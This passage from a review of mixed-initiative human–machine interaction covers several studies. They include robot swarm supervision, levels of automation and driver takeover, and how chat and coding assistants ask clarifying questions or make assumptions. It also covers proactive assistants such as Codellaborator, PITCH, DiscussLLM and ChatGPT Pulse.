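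Robots in the mixed arrangement travelled as far as those in the robots-only one but covered less of the map, because they went over some ground repeatedly. The repeated passes may still have been useful. If each pass has an independent 25% chance of finding an object, a second pass raises the overall chance of finding it to 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

Hardin and Goodrich concluded that the mixed arrangement was best overall because it ranked first on more measures than either alternative. Its advantage over supervisor-only control is less certain. The two tied on the number of people found, and the reported test for probability of success compared all three arrangements together, so the gap between the best two may be due to chance. The supervisor benefited more clearly, spending less time managing robots and sorting items faster. The first experiment also suggests that who may change the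 level matters less when the robots search well by themselves.

Participants did not always use their authority well. They often overrode the robots, and sometimes sent them across the map when uncommitted robots were closer. Hardin and Goodrich think this offset some of the benefit of knowing where to look. But while a participant concentrated on one missing person, other robots kept searching elsewhere.

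They listed three requirements for mixed initiative in large teams. The person and the robots must be good at different things, the robots must be able to make progress without waiting, and the person must be able to direct many robots quickly. In a ten-minute trial, a supervisor who dealt with 200 robots one at a time would have three seconds for each.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe how a person and a machine share decisions with a numbered scale. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later developed it further. Applied to a robot choosing where to search next, the ten levels are:

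| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1 | It offers no help, and the supervisor chooses the area. |
| 2 | It lists every area it could search. |
| 3 | It narrows the list to a few areas. |
| 4 | It recommends one area. |
| 5 | It goes to the recommended area if the supervisor approves. |
| 6 | It goes there unless the supervisor objects within a set time. |
| 7 | It goes there and then informs the supervisor. |
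| 8 | It goes there and informs the supervisor only if asked. |
| 9 | It goes there and informs the supervisor only if its software rates the news as worth reporting. |
| 10 | It chooses the area and goes there, ignoring the supervisor. |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In all of Hardin and Goodrich's arrangements, the robots gathered information and moved around by themselves, while the participant judged what they had found. The arrangements differed mainly in who chose the action, and a single level for the whole system would not show that difference.

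Hardin and Goodrich were testing who may change how much a robot decides. The scale leaves this out, even with a separate number for each stage, because it only describes how the robot and the supervisor share a decision at one moment. A robot that picks its own area is at the same level whether or not the supervisor could stop it from doing so a minute later.

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied these levels to 36 systems for exploring data through charts and other graphics. Twenty were at level 3, where the software offers the user a few options. None exceeded the level at which the software acts and then informs the user. The review concludes that mixed initiative requires a level of automation that suits the task and the people, not necessarily a high one.

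### The objection that automation changes the person's work

Designers have long divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that this method cannot succeed because it assumes a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing anything else. In practice, they wrote, automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

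Participants in the search experiment sorted items in all three arrangements, but in the harder search it took them 163, 923 or 550 steps per item, depending on what else they had to do. A list of strengths might correctly include people's ability to recognise a backpack item and to choose where to search, but it would not show that choosing where to search slows down their recognition of items.

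Two years before Dekker and Woods made a similar point, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can give operators new coordination work. In their model, designers provisionally choose a level of automation, then check how it affects the operator's workload, awareness, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. Used this way, the scale is a starting point for studying the effects that concerned Dekker and Woods.

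This defence works only if the model can predict those effects. Responding to an article by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of people who design real workplaces. The scale may therefore still be useful for describing a design even when it predicts poorly how well the design will work.

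### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, objected to the scale for a different reason. They distinguished between a robot's ability to do a task without help and its authority to do so. Numbered levels mostly describe authority, and in their view most work on mixed initiative does too. Their chart has three axes, one more than Shneiderman's: ability, authority, and how well a robot can support others who depend on it and cope with its own dependence on them.

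Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that one activity cannot go ahead without the other. A robot entering a room with only one door depends on that door in this way. Other dependencies are "soft", meaning that the help is useful but not essential, as with a warning that it has started to rain. In a monitoring dependency, one party needs to know when another has finished or when something has become available.

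When only the participant could change the robots' level of autonomy in Hardin and Goodrich's study, the robots depended on participants to monitor them. The robots were idle 18% of the time, partly because participants did not notice that they had finished or had trouble finding them on the screen. A clear signal from each idle group could have helped without changing the robots' authority or their level on the autonomy scale.

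Johnson and colleagues supported their approach with a pilot study of 12 people in teams of two to eight. The teams had to collect coloured blocks from nine simulated rooms and deliver them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in but could talk freely. Typically, about 60% of their communication consisted of updates on their progress or what was in the rooms. As the order became more complicated, progress updates became the most common kind.

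The study shows how much people tell each other even in a simple task. But all the players were human, and Johnson and colleagues described the results as preliminary. The study did not test whether robots designed this way work better with people than robots designed by choosing a level of autonomy.

Johnson and colleagues' criticism of mixed initiative fits some versions better than others. For example, warning someone about rain is unsolicited reporting, which Allen already counted as mixed initiative. Johnson and colleagues credit mixed-initiative research with showing that control can shift through interaction and negotiation. Their approach goes further by asking designers to work out which information each party will need, and to build both the robot that provides it and the robot that can use it.

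Goodrich later returned to the question with two other roboticists. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, pointed out that Sheridan's levels describe a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in what a robot does. The levels take the robot's ability for granted. For ability, they proposed a measure called fulfilment:

fulfilment = successful courses of behaviour / all possible courses of behaviour

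A course of behaviour is successful if it reaches the goal within the time limit without help. If a robot's program could lead to 100 equally weighted courses and 80 of them succeed, its fulfilment is 0.8, and the 20 that fail indicate how much it needs help from people or other robots. A thermostat can score 1, even though it can do very little, because its only goal is to keep a room cool. Designers therefore need to know what a robot can do as well as how often it succeeds, but they cannot tell from either figure who should be in charge.

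Engineers still find levels of autonomy practical for running a team. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses three: the robots find and share out tasks themselves, they carry out tasks that the operator specifies, or the operator drives them. The operator can change the level for one robot or the whole team during a mission. In an outdoor rehearsal for exploring the Moon, one operator supervised five robots, which completed 82.3% of their tasks even though one robot failed completely.

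Oberacker and colleagues reported an "autonomy ratio" of 86% and an operator workload of "only 78.2%". At that workload, the operator had limited capacity for more robots, far short of the 200 in Hardin and Goodrich's simulation. Real robots fail in more ways than simulated ones, and the MOSAIC team also had to take scientific measurements. The trial did not include a team with fixed autonomy levels for comparison, so it shows that one person can run such a mission but not how much changing the levels helped.

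### When a supervisor has to take over

A person needs situation awareness to know when to override a robot. This means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. People maintain much of this awareness by doing the task. A driver who is steering has recently checked the mirrors and felt how the road surface affects the car. Someone who has let the car drive itself for half an hour may have to learn all this after an alarm sounds.

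In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argued that having a human present does not guarantee human control. The person may lack the information to intervene sensibly, or may control only part of the system. People can also lose the skills they need to take over if they rarely use them. Methnani and colleagues recommended systems whose autonomy can change with the situation, but the person has to catch up whenever control shifts towards the human.

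Automation can increase an operator's situation awareness as well as reduce it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment that automated different parts of a control task. When the computer chose between the options, operators had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated the options together than when either did so alone.

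In a car, the time needed to catch up can be dangerous. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels nearly 140 metres in that time. Researchers study this in simulators. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), the car drove itself until a voice asked the participant to take over because of a hazard ahead. In one condition, participants had been doing a memory task, comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

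A driver who takes the wheel quickly does not necessarily drive well afterwards, so *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measured reaction times separately from the quality of the takeover, which it assessed both objectively and by asking the drivers. Participants took over in nine scenarios combining three traffic densities with three activities unrelated to driving. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used sensors on the pedals and steering wheel to record the first seconds after the handover, when drivers' mental state changes quickly and the risk is higher.

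One possible remedy is to avoid complete handovers. Under "traded" control, either the driver or the car steers, while under "shared" control both steer at once, so the driver can feel the car's corrections through the wheel. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate which arrangement deals better with the pitfalls of automation. Shared control keeps the driver involved, so it does not free them to do something else.

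Supervisors of robots must also decide when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robotics or AI, and five had a lot. Everyone saw the same recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. Participants could step in once per tunnel system by marking a point for the robot to drive to.

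The researchers compared when each person stepped in with a baseline, the moment the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stalled or came near an obstacle. More experienced people gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself and stepped in closer to the baseline. The tunnel system affected timing more than expertise did (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.10), so even an experienced supervisor's timing depends heavily on what goes wrong.

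Early help can save time if the robot is about to fail, so stepping in later is not necessarily better. The supervisors in the experiment were also watching one robot and expecting trouble, which is much easier than taking over suddenly after doing something else. Hardin and Goodrich's participants had 200 robots to follow, but they never had to rescue the search after the robots' software suddenly failed.

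Jiang and colleagues concluded that supervisors need to be able to step in on their own initiative and that robots should also be able to ask for help. When robots can ask, the supervisor doesn't have to notice every problem, but a robot can ask only if it detects that something is wrong. Detecting a problem is fairly easy when the robot's wheels or tracks are turning but it isn't moving, and harder when it is driving smoothly through a tunnel it has already explored.

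## Chat assistants: asking a question or assuming an answer

A chat assistant can ask for a missing detail only if it detects that something is missing. People often leave details out of a request or mention them at different times. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in about half of the chat conversations studied, part of the request appeared only in earlier messages. When a detail is missing, the assistant can take the dialogue initiative by asking a clarifying question, or it can assume an answer. If it assumes an answer, it makes part of the user's decision, often without saying so.

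### Requests that arrive in pieces

In February 2026, Philippe Laban of Microsoft Research and his team gave models from GPT-5 onward the same tasks with the details either in one message or spread over several. Scores were on average 33% lower when the details were spread out, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

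Two tests from September 2026 found smaller losses, but they used different scoring. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) gave ten models a document search. Answers were 11.7% worse on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% worse when it used only the latest one. None of the three tests included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

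All three follow a method that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

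GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. If the assistant asked a clarifying question, the simulated user could reply with the matching piece. The assistant was not told that more details would follow.

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times on 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. All the models did worse on all six kinds of task when the instructions were split, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's scores out of 100 were typical:

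| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces listed in one message | Pieces spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summary of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores for the listed pieces averaged 95.1% of those for the complete instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the published version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant could try an answer after every message and that only its best attempt counted. A premature answer therefore lowered the score only through its effect on the rest of the conversation.

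### Lower ability and lower reliability

Laban and colleagues used the repeated runs to divide the loss into two parts, ability and unreliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, which is close to its best run. Unreliability was the gap between that score and the 10th percentile, which is close to its worst run. A model whose good runs score 80 and whose bad runs score 30 has an ability of 80 and an unreliability of 50.

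Splitting the instructions lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but users could be much less sure of getting a good result. Making the models' output less random hardly helped when instructions were split, since a single different word early in a conversation can change everything after it. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with split ones.

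Laban and colleagues found that models often gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on that answer when later details contradicted it. The models also neglected details from the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

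In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became unreliable even when an instruction was split across only two messages. Translation was an exception. Quality held up when the user supplied a document a few sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely changes how to translate the earlier ones.

Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that listed every detail again. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same list was the only message. The model had all the information by then, so the remaining shortfall came from the earlier messages.

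Li and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the models' own earlier replies by replacing those replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 51% of failures into successes but 15% of successes into failures. It helped most with commands to other software and made programming results worse, presumably because earlier replies contained useful code as well as mistakes. Deleting an assistant's past replies is a poor general remedy. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the assistant list everything they have asked for, then paste the list into a new conversation.

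Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to models misunderstanding what users mean rather than to a lack of ability. This explanation is compatible with the small fall in ability that Laban and colleagues measured. It is also compatible with the results of Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), who, in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to respond to instructions split across messages as they already responded to complete ones. The models recovered 92 to 100% of their single-message performance without learning from a stronger model.

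### Why a model may learn to answer at once

Developers commonly train chat models on ratings of single replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same message, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A complete draft looks helpful immediately, but a question becomes useful only after the user answers it, and the rater does not see that answer or the reply that follows.

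*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect with a request for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply contained a full program, which also removed punctuation and common words without being asked to. The other asked which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. The program scored higher on helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on correctness, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored much higher only on a measure that took later turns into account.

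GPT-4o's behaviour fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues tested it on ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification in only 15% of the ambiguous cases. But this does not show that the ratings caused it to ask so rarely, because other parts of its training could have.

### CollabLLM: training on how the conversation turns out

Wu and colleagues changed what the training rewards. Their method has five steps:

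1. The model writes different possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the model cannot see, and continues the conversation after each reply.
3. A program scores each continuation. It takes the quality of the result, subtracts up to 1 for length, and adds a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for how engaging the conversation was.
4. The average score of a reply's continuations becomes the reward for that reply.
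5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking about the splitting method leads to a correct program in 8 of 10 continuations, and guessing does so in 4 of 10. The length penalty is 0.2 for asking and 0.3 for guessing, and both get 0.5 for engagement. Asking then scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, and guessing scores 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6. Simulating a whole conversation for every reply would take a lot of computation, and Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

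They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model only instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, one trained version made large relative gains, though its scores were still low. It solved 13% of programming tasks, against 11% for the instructed model and 9.3% for the untrained one. For maths, the figures were 16.5%, 12.5% and 11% respectively.

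Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the instructed model, which often asked needless questions. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM also drew a complaint about having to repeat information.

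Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, which suits an assistant that develops a text through discussion. The study therefore provides little evidence about users who want a usable draft after one or two messages. Participants also rated their own documents, so the quality scores partly reflect how much they enjoyed the process.

In the test with ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, far more often than GPT-4o. But it also asked in 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, CollabLLM makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 38% of users' questions are ambiguous, so GPT-4o's approach would be better for an assistant that gets mostly clear requests.

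### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Asking matters more when the assistant will build a whole program from the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request and some files, questioned a simulated client until it chose to stop, then wrote the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every test.

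The agents had to find out how the client would run the software, what it would take as input and what it should produce. They also had to discover the client's own rules. In an invented booking example that accompanies the study, an agent would need to establish which cancellations qualify for a refund. For two of the models, the experiment included versions with no questions and with complete requirements from the start:

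| Tasks passed | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance Luna lost to missing information and 52% of what GLM lost. Luna could gain another 26 percentage points by asking better questions or making better use of the answers. The remaining 25 points depend on its programming ability, because it failed those tasks even with complete requirements.

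GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks after asking. In a separate run, Li, Wang and colleagues questioned each agent about what the client wanted. Astra earned 87.5% of the available marks and Luna 71.8%. Depending on the model, agents still misdescribed 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

The agents had instructions to clarify the request, so these results do not show whether they would have noticed the gaps by themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) treats noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer as three separate steps. In its tests on faults in existing software, interaction improved results by up to 74%.

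### One request, handled twice

In a hypothetical example, Ana asks an assistant to write an email to her landlord about her broken heating. She does not say whether she has reported the problem before, which affects how firm the email should be.

The assistant could ask, "Have you already told him about this?" Ana answers, and it writes the email. Or it could write the email immediately and add, "I've assumed this is your first report. Tell me if it isn't." Suppose that Ana needs 5 seconds to read the question or the assumption, 10 to reply and 30 to read a draft. Her total time is then:

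| | First report | She has reported it before |
|---|---|---|
| Question first | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Assumption above the draft | 35 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Assumption below the draft | 35 seconds | 75 seconds |

If the assistant states its assumption after the draft and the assumption is wrong, Ana reads a useless draft before she discovers the mistake. The draft then saves time on average only if the assumption is right more than three quarters of the time. If the assistant states the assumption first, she can correct it without reading the draft, and she never spends longer than if the assistant had asked a question. Leaving the assumption unstated is riskiest, because she may send a friendly first notice to a landlord who has already ignored two.

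The calculation assumes that the assistant handles the correction properly. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied corrections in conversations about maths problems and found that some models almost completely resisted justified ones, while others were easily manipulated. A wrong draft also stays in the conversation, where it may mislead the model later. Asking a question first avoids both problems. It is also better when a wrong assumption would waste hours of an agent's work, as it could in the Upwork tasks.

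### The case for asking less

Ana's 45 seconds include only one question. An assistant that also asked about the tone, the length and the landlord's name could take her longer than writing the email herself. Under Horvitz's rule, LookOut already weighed the nuisance of a question against its benefit. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, judging whether they ask useful questions efficiently and stop at the right time. In its tests, some prompting methods made models more efficient, while others made them better at finding out what the user wanted, so a designer may have to choose.

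Users also may not know the answer. Someone who needs a program because they cannot write one is unlikely to have a view on how to split text. A sensible default, with a sentence explaining what it does, helps that person more than a choice between technical terms.

People sometimes discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. After reading a polite draft, Ana may realise that she wants to give the landlord a deadline, which a question about earlier reports would not have brought up. The designers of TRAINS-95 had it propose routes early for the same reason. Questions can have this effect too. One participant in the CollabLLM study praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of".

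### How far simulated users can settle the question

Most of this evidence comes from language models simulating users. Simulation makes it practical to run the same request hundreds of times and change only one thing, such as whether the details arrive together. These tests are enough to show that models handle the same information worse when it arrives in pieces.

Whether real conversations go better or worse than the simulated ones is less clear. Laban and colleagues think their simulations underestimate the problem, because real users misunderstand terms, change their minds and sometimes never supply a missing detail. But their simulated user only revealed the next piece of the request. A real person who saw a wrong answer might explain the mistake or repeat an important condition, which could help the assistant recover.

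Results from real patients' questions are consistent with the simulations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 by the third. However, later questions may have been harder, and the study did not test a version with all the information in one message.

Simulated users are least useful for measuring how many questions people will accept. The simulated client in the Upwork tasks had the complete requirements and would answer any number of questions, and a second model checked its replies for accuracy. The gains from asking are therefore close to a best case. A real client might answer half the questions, contradict an earlier reply or hire someone else.

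Better instructions may not make a simulated user behave like a person. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found that language models failed to reproduce known effects in simulated social situations, even effects they could predict correctly when asked. More background information did not significantly help, but changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the results. The study did not simulate people using an assistant, but a designer who relies on one simulated user to decide how often an assistant should ask questions runs a similar risk. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by testing their assistant, CollabLLM, on people as well. Both the people and the simulated users did better with it than with a model that was only instructed to ask questions.

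## Proactive assistants: offering help that nobody asked for

A proactive assistant offers a warning, a suggestion or a piece of finished work without being asked, whereas a chat assistant asks a clarifying question only after someone has made a request. Microsoft's Office Assistant, which offered tips on writing letters, gave proactive help a bad reputation in the 1990s. A language model can make far more relevant suggestions because it can read what someone is working on and tailor its suggestions to it. Recent experiments show that choosing a good moment to offer them is still difficult.

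### Triggers in a code editor

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, a programming assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The software tracks edits, cursor position, selected text and the program's output. When one of six events occurs, it sends GPT-4 the surrounding code, and the model picks from a short list of actions that usually includes doing nothing.

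| Event in the editor | What the assistant may do | How programmers responded |
|---|---|---|
| They paste several lines | Point out problems or add documentation | Engaged with 73% of offers |
| They write a comment and start a new line | Write code to match it or answer a question | Engaged with 69% of 78 offers |
| They run the program | Offer help with any errors | Engaged with 67% of 102 offers |
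| They finish a block of code | Suggest improvements | Ignored about half of 107 offers |
| They do nothing for 30 seconds | Offer help | Were often thinking and did not want it |
| They keep text selected for 15 seconds | Explain or check it | Had sometimes selected it only to focus on it |

If a programmer ignores an offer that followed a pause, the assistant waits 30 seconds longer before offering again. It also cancels any pending action when the programmer starts a conversation with it.

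Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, such as an event scheduler, using a different version of the assistant for each. One version replied only when asked. Another used the triggers but gave no sign of what it was working on. The full version had its own visible cursor, status notes such as "Writing code..." and conversations attached to particular lines. The averages were:

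| | Only when asked | Unprompted, no visible presence | Unprompted, visible presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students took about 17 minutes per program, with no significant difference between versions. Pu and colleagues suggest students interpreted unprompted help faster because it arrived at the right time. The messages may also have been simpler, since many only acknowledged a finished block of code. The visible cursor seems to have reduced disruption, but the difference between the two unprompted versions could be due to chance.

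Debugging accounted for 26% of all exchanges with the assistant but only 7% of the disruptions. A programmer who has just seen an error message has a clear reason to want help. Even so, two students opposed unprompted help after an error because they feared it would introduce more errors.

### Letting users set the delay

A pause was a poor trigger in Codellaborator partly because the designers had to guess how long a pause meant trouble. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, let users choose the length. They asked 66 people to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a small grid to free a red one. The participants were in three groups of 22:

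- One group had no help.
- One group could press a button and choose how many moves the software should make.
- One group set a delay and a number of moves before each puzzle. The software made those moves whenever they had been inactive for that long.

The helper was a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, so both groups had equally good help available. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3. Participants lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the software made, and their bonus depended on what remained.

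The button and timer groups both wasted fewer moves than the group without help, but neither got significantly further. The timer group also had significantly less money left than the group without help. The button and timer groups used similar amounts of help. On a scale of 1 to 7, the timer group rated the software's helpfulness at 5.0 on average and the button group at 4.1.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the way help arrives shapes people's experience, whatever the result, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.097) until they adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Both could depend on whether someone had a button or a timer, so the adjusted result is hard to interpret.

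The study gives better evidence about pauses. In the button group, a participant's pause before asking for help was typically longer than about 92% of their other pauses on the same puzzle. A long pause was therefore a fairly good sign that someone was stuck. But people differed in whether they wanted help at that point. In the group without help, 10 of the 12 participants who planned their moves said they would want help only on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error would have liked it to arrive after failed attempts.

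### Two weeks of daily check-ins

People may welcome an assistant for an hour but tire of it within days. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) followed 12 graduate students who used a planning coach called PITCH for 14 days in October 2024. PITCH, which also ran on GPT-4, messaged each student on Slack, a workplace chat program, every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. For one week it pursued the same general goals every day, and for the other it rotated through specific ones such as mindfulness or physical activity.

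Ten students took up at least one suggestion. Five sent PITCH unprompted updates between check-ins. One of them reported finishing three tasks and "having lunch now", which suggests they felt accountable to it. But 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%) ended with PITCH's last message unanswered. Some students may have lost interest, while others may have got what they needed and gone to work.

Students accepted a suggestion in 10.5% of their messages under the rotating goals, compared with 6.6% under the fixed goals, but they also refused more often (3.7% compared with 1.2%). PITCH tended to insist on the day's goal. When one student wrote "please don't generalize productivity for me" and explained that breaks interrupted their flow, it proposed scheduling a break in advance.

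Abbas and colleagues did not include a comparison group without a coach, so their study shows how people respond to daily check-ins but not whether the check-ins improved their planning.

### Training a model to stay silent

Designers wrote the rules that told Codellaborator and PITCH when to speak. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to decide whether to speak after each turn of a group discussion. They taught it a special marker that means "say nothing". If the model generates this marker first, it stops; otherwise, it writes a contribution.

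Few real discussions are labelled with good moments for an assistant to step in, so researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write artificial ones. For each question taken from Yahoo! Answers, the model invented a setting and chose a reason for an assistant to speak, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. It then wrote a discussion between two to six people in which the assistant spoke exactly once. In one discussion, two people attribute the American emergency number 911 to the Titanic, and the assistant corrects them.

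The training penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the right output:

penalty = −(1/Σmᵢ) × Σ mᵢ log P(tᵢ | all earlier text)

Here tᵢ is a token (a word or part of one), and mᵢ is 1 for the silence markers and the assistant's words, and 0 for everything the people say. The model therefore learns when to speak and what to say, but not how to imitate the other participants. If silence is right and the model gives the silence marker a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61.

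Patel and colleagues also tried splitting the job between a small classifier, which decided whether to speak, and a large model, which wrote the contribution only when needed. The single trained model stayed silent in 96.6% of the turns when it should have, the classifier in 93.2%, and Llama 3 without this training in 81.7%. The classifier was about five times faster than the single model and needed 0.47 GB of graphics memory, compared with 15.47 GB.

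### False alarms and missed chances

Precision and recall are useful measures for scoring offers of help. Precision is the share of offers that people wanted, so false alarms lower it. Recall is how often the assistant offered help when people wanted it, so missed chances lower it.

Codellaborator made 398 unprompted offers. Students engaged with 212 of them, found 48 disruptive, and ignored or did not notice the other 138. If engagement means the student wanted the offer, precision was 212/398, or 53%. Pu and colleagues did not count the moments when a student would have welcomed help but got no offer. If observers had found 53 such moments, recall would have been 212/(212 + 53), or 80%.

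A designer could make the assistant more cautious by keeping only two triggers, running the program and writing a comment. These produced 180 of the offers, and students engaged with about 122:

| | All six triggers | Two triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted offers | 212 | 122 |
| False alarms | 186 | 58 |
| Missed chances (partly invented) | 53 | 143 |
| Precision | 53% | 68% |
| Recall | 80% | 46% |
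| F1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

F1, a common way to combine the two measures, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is higher for the version with all six triggers, but it doesn't account for how much a false alarm bothers people. Suppose that a wanted offer adds 1 unit of value and a false alarm subtracts c. The total value is then 212 − 186c with six triggers and 122 − 58c with two, and these are equal when c is about 0.7. If a false alarm does more than 70% as much harm as a wanted offer does good, the version with two triggers is better, despite its lower F1. An unread chat message probably does much less harm than that, while an unexpected change to someone's code may do more.

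The accuracy figures for DiscussLLM measure only how well a model avoids false alarms, so a model that never spoke would score 100%. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong interruptions than useful ones when good moments to speak are rare. Suppose a meeting has 200 turns when the assistant should be silent and five when it should speak. At 96.6% accuracy, the single model would interrupt wrongly about seven times. If it also caught all five good moments, its precision would be 5/12, or 42%. A real meeting may have no good moment to speak, but every discussion in the training data had one.

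### ChatGPT Pulse and its replacement

In September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, an assistant that prepared material unprompted. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the company argued that asking questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". Pulse researched topics overnight, based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and showed the results as a set of cards in the morning. Someone who had asked about improving a garden and mentioned loving tomatoes might get a card on which variety to grow. Users could also request topics for the next day. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

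OpenAI released Pulse as a preview for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan and warned that it might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. OpenAI reported that many of the college students who tested it early began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

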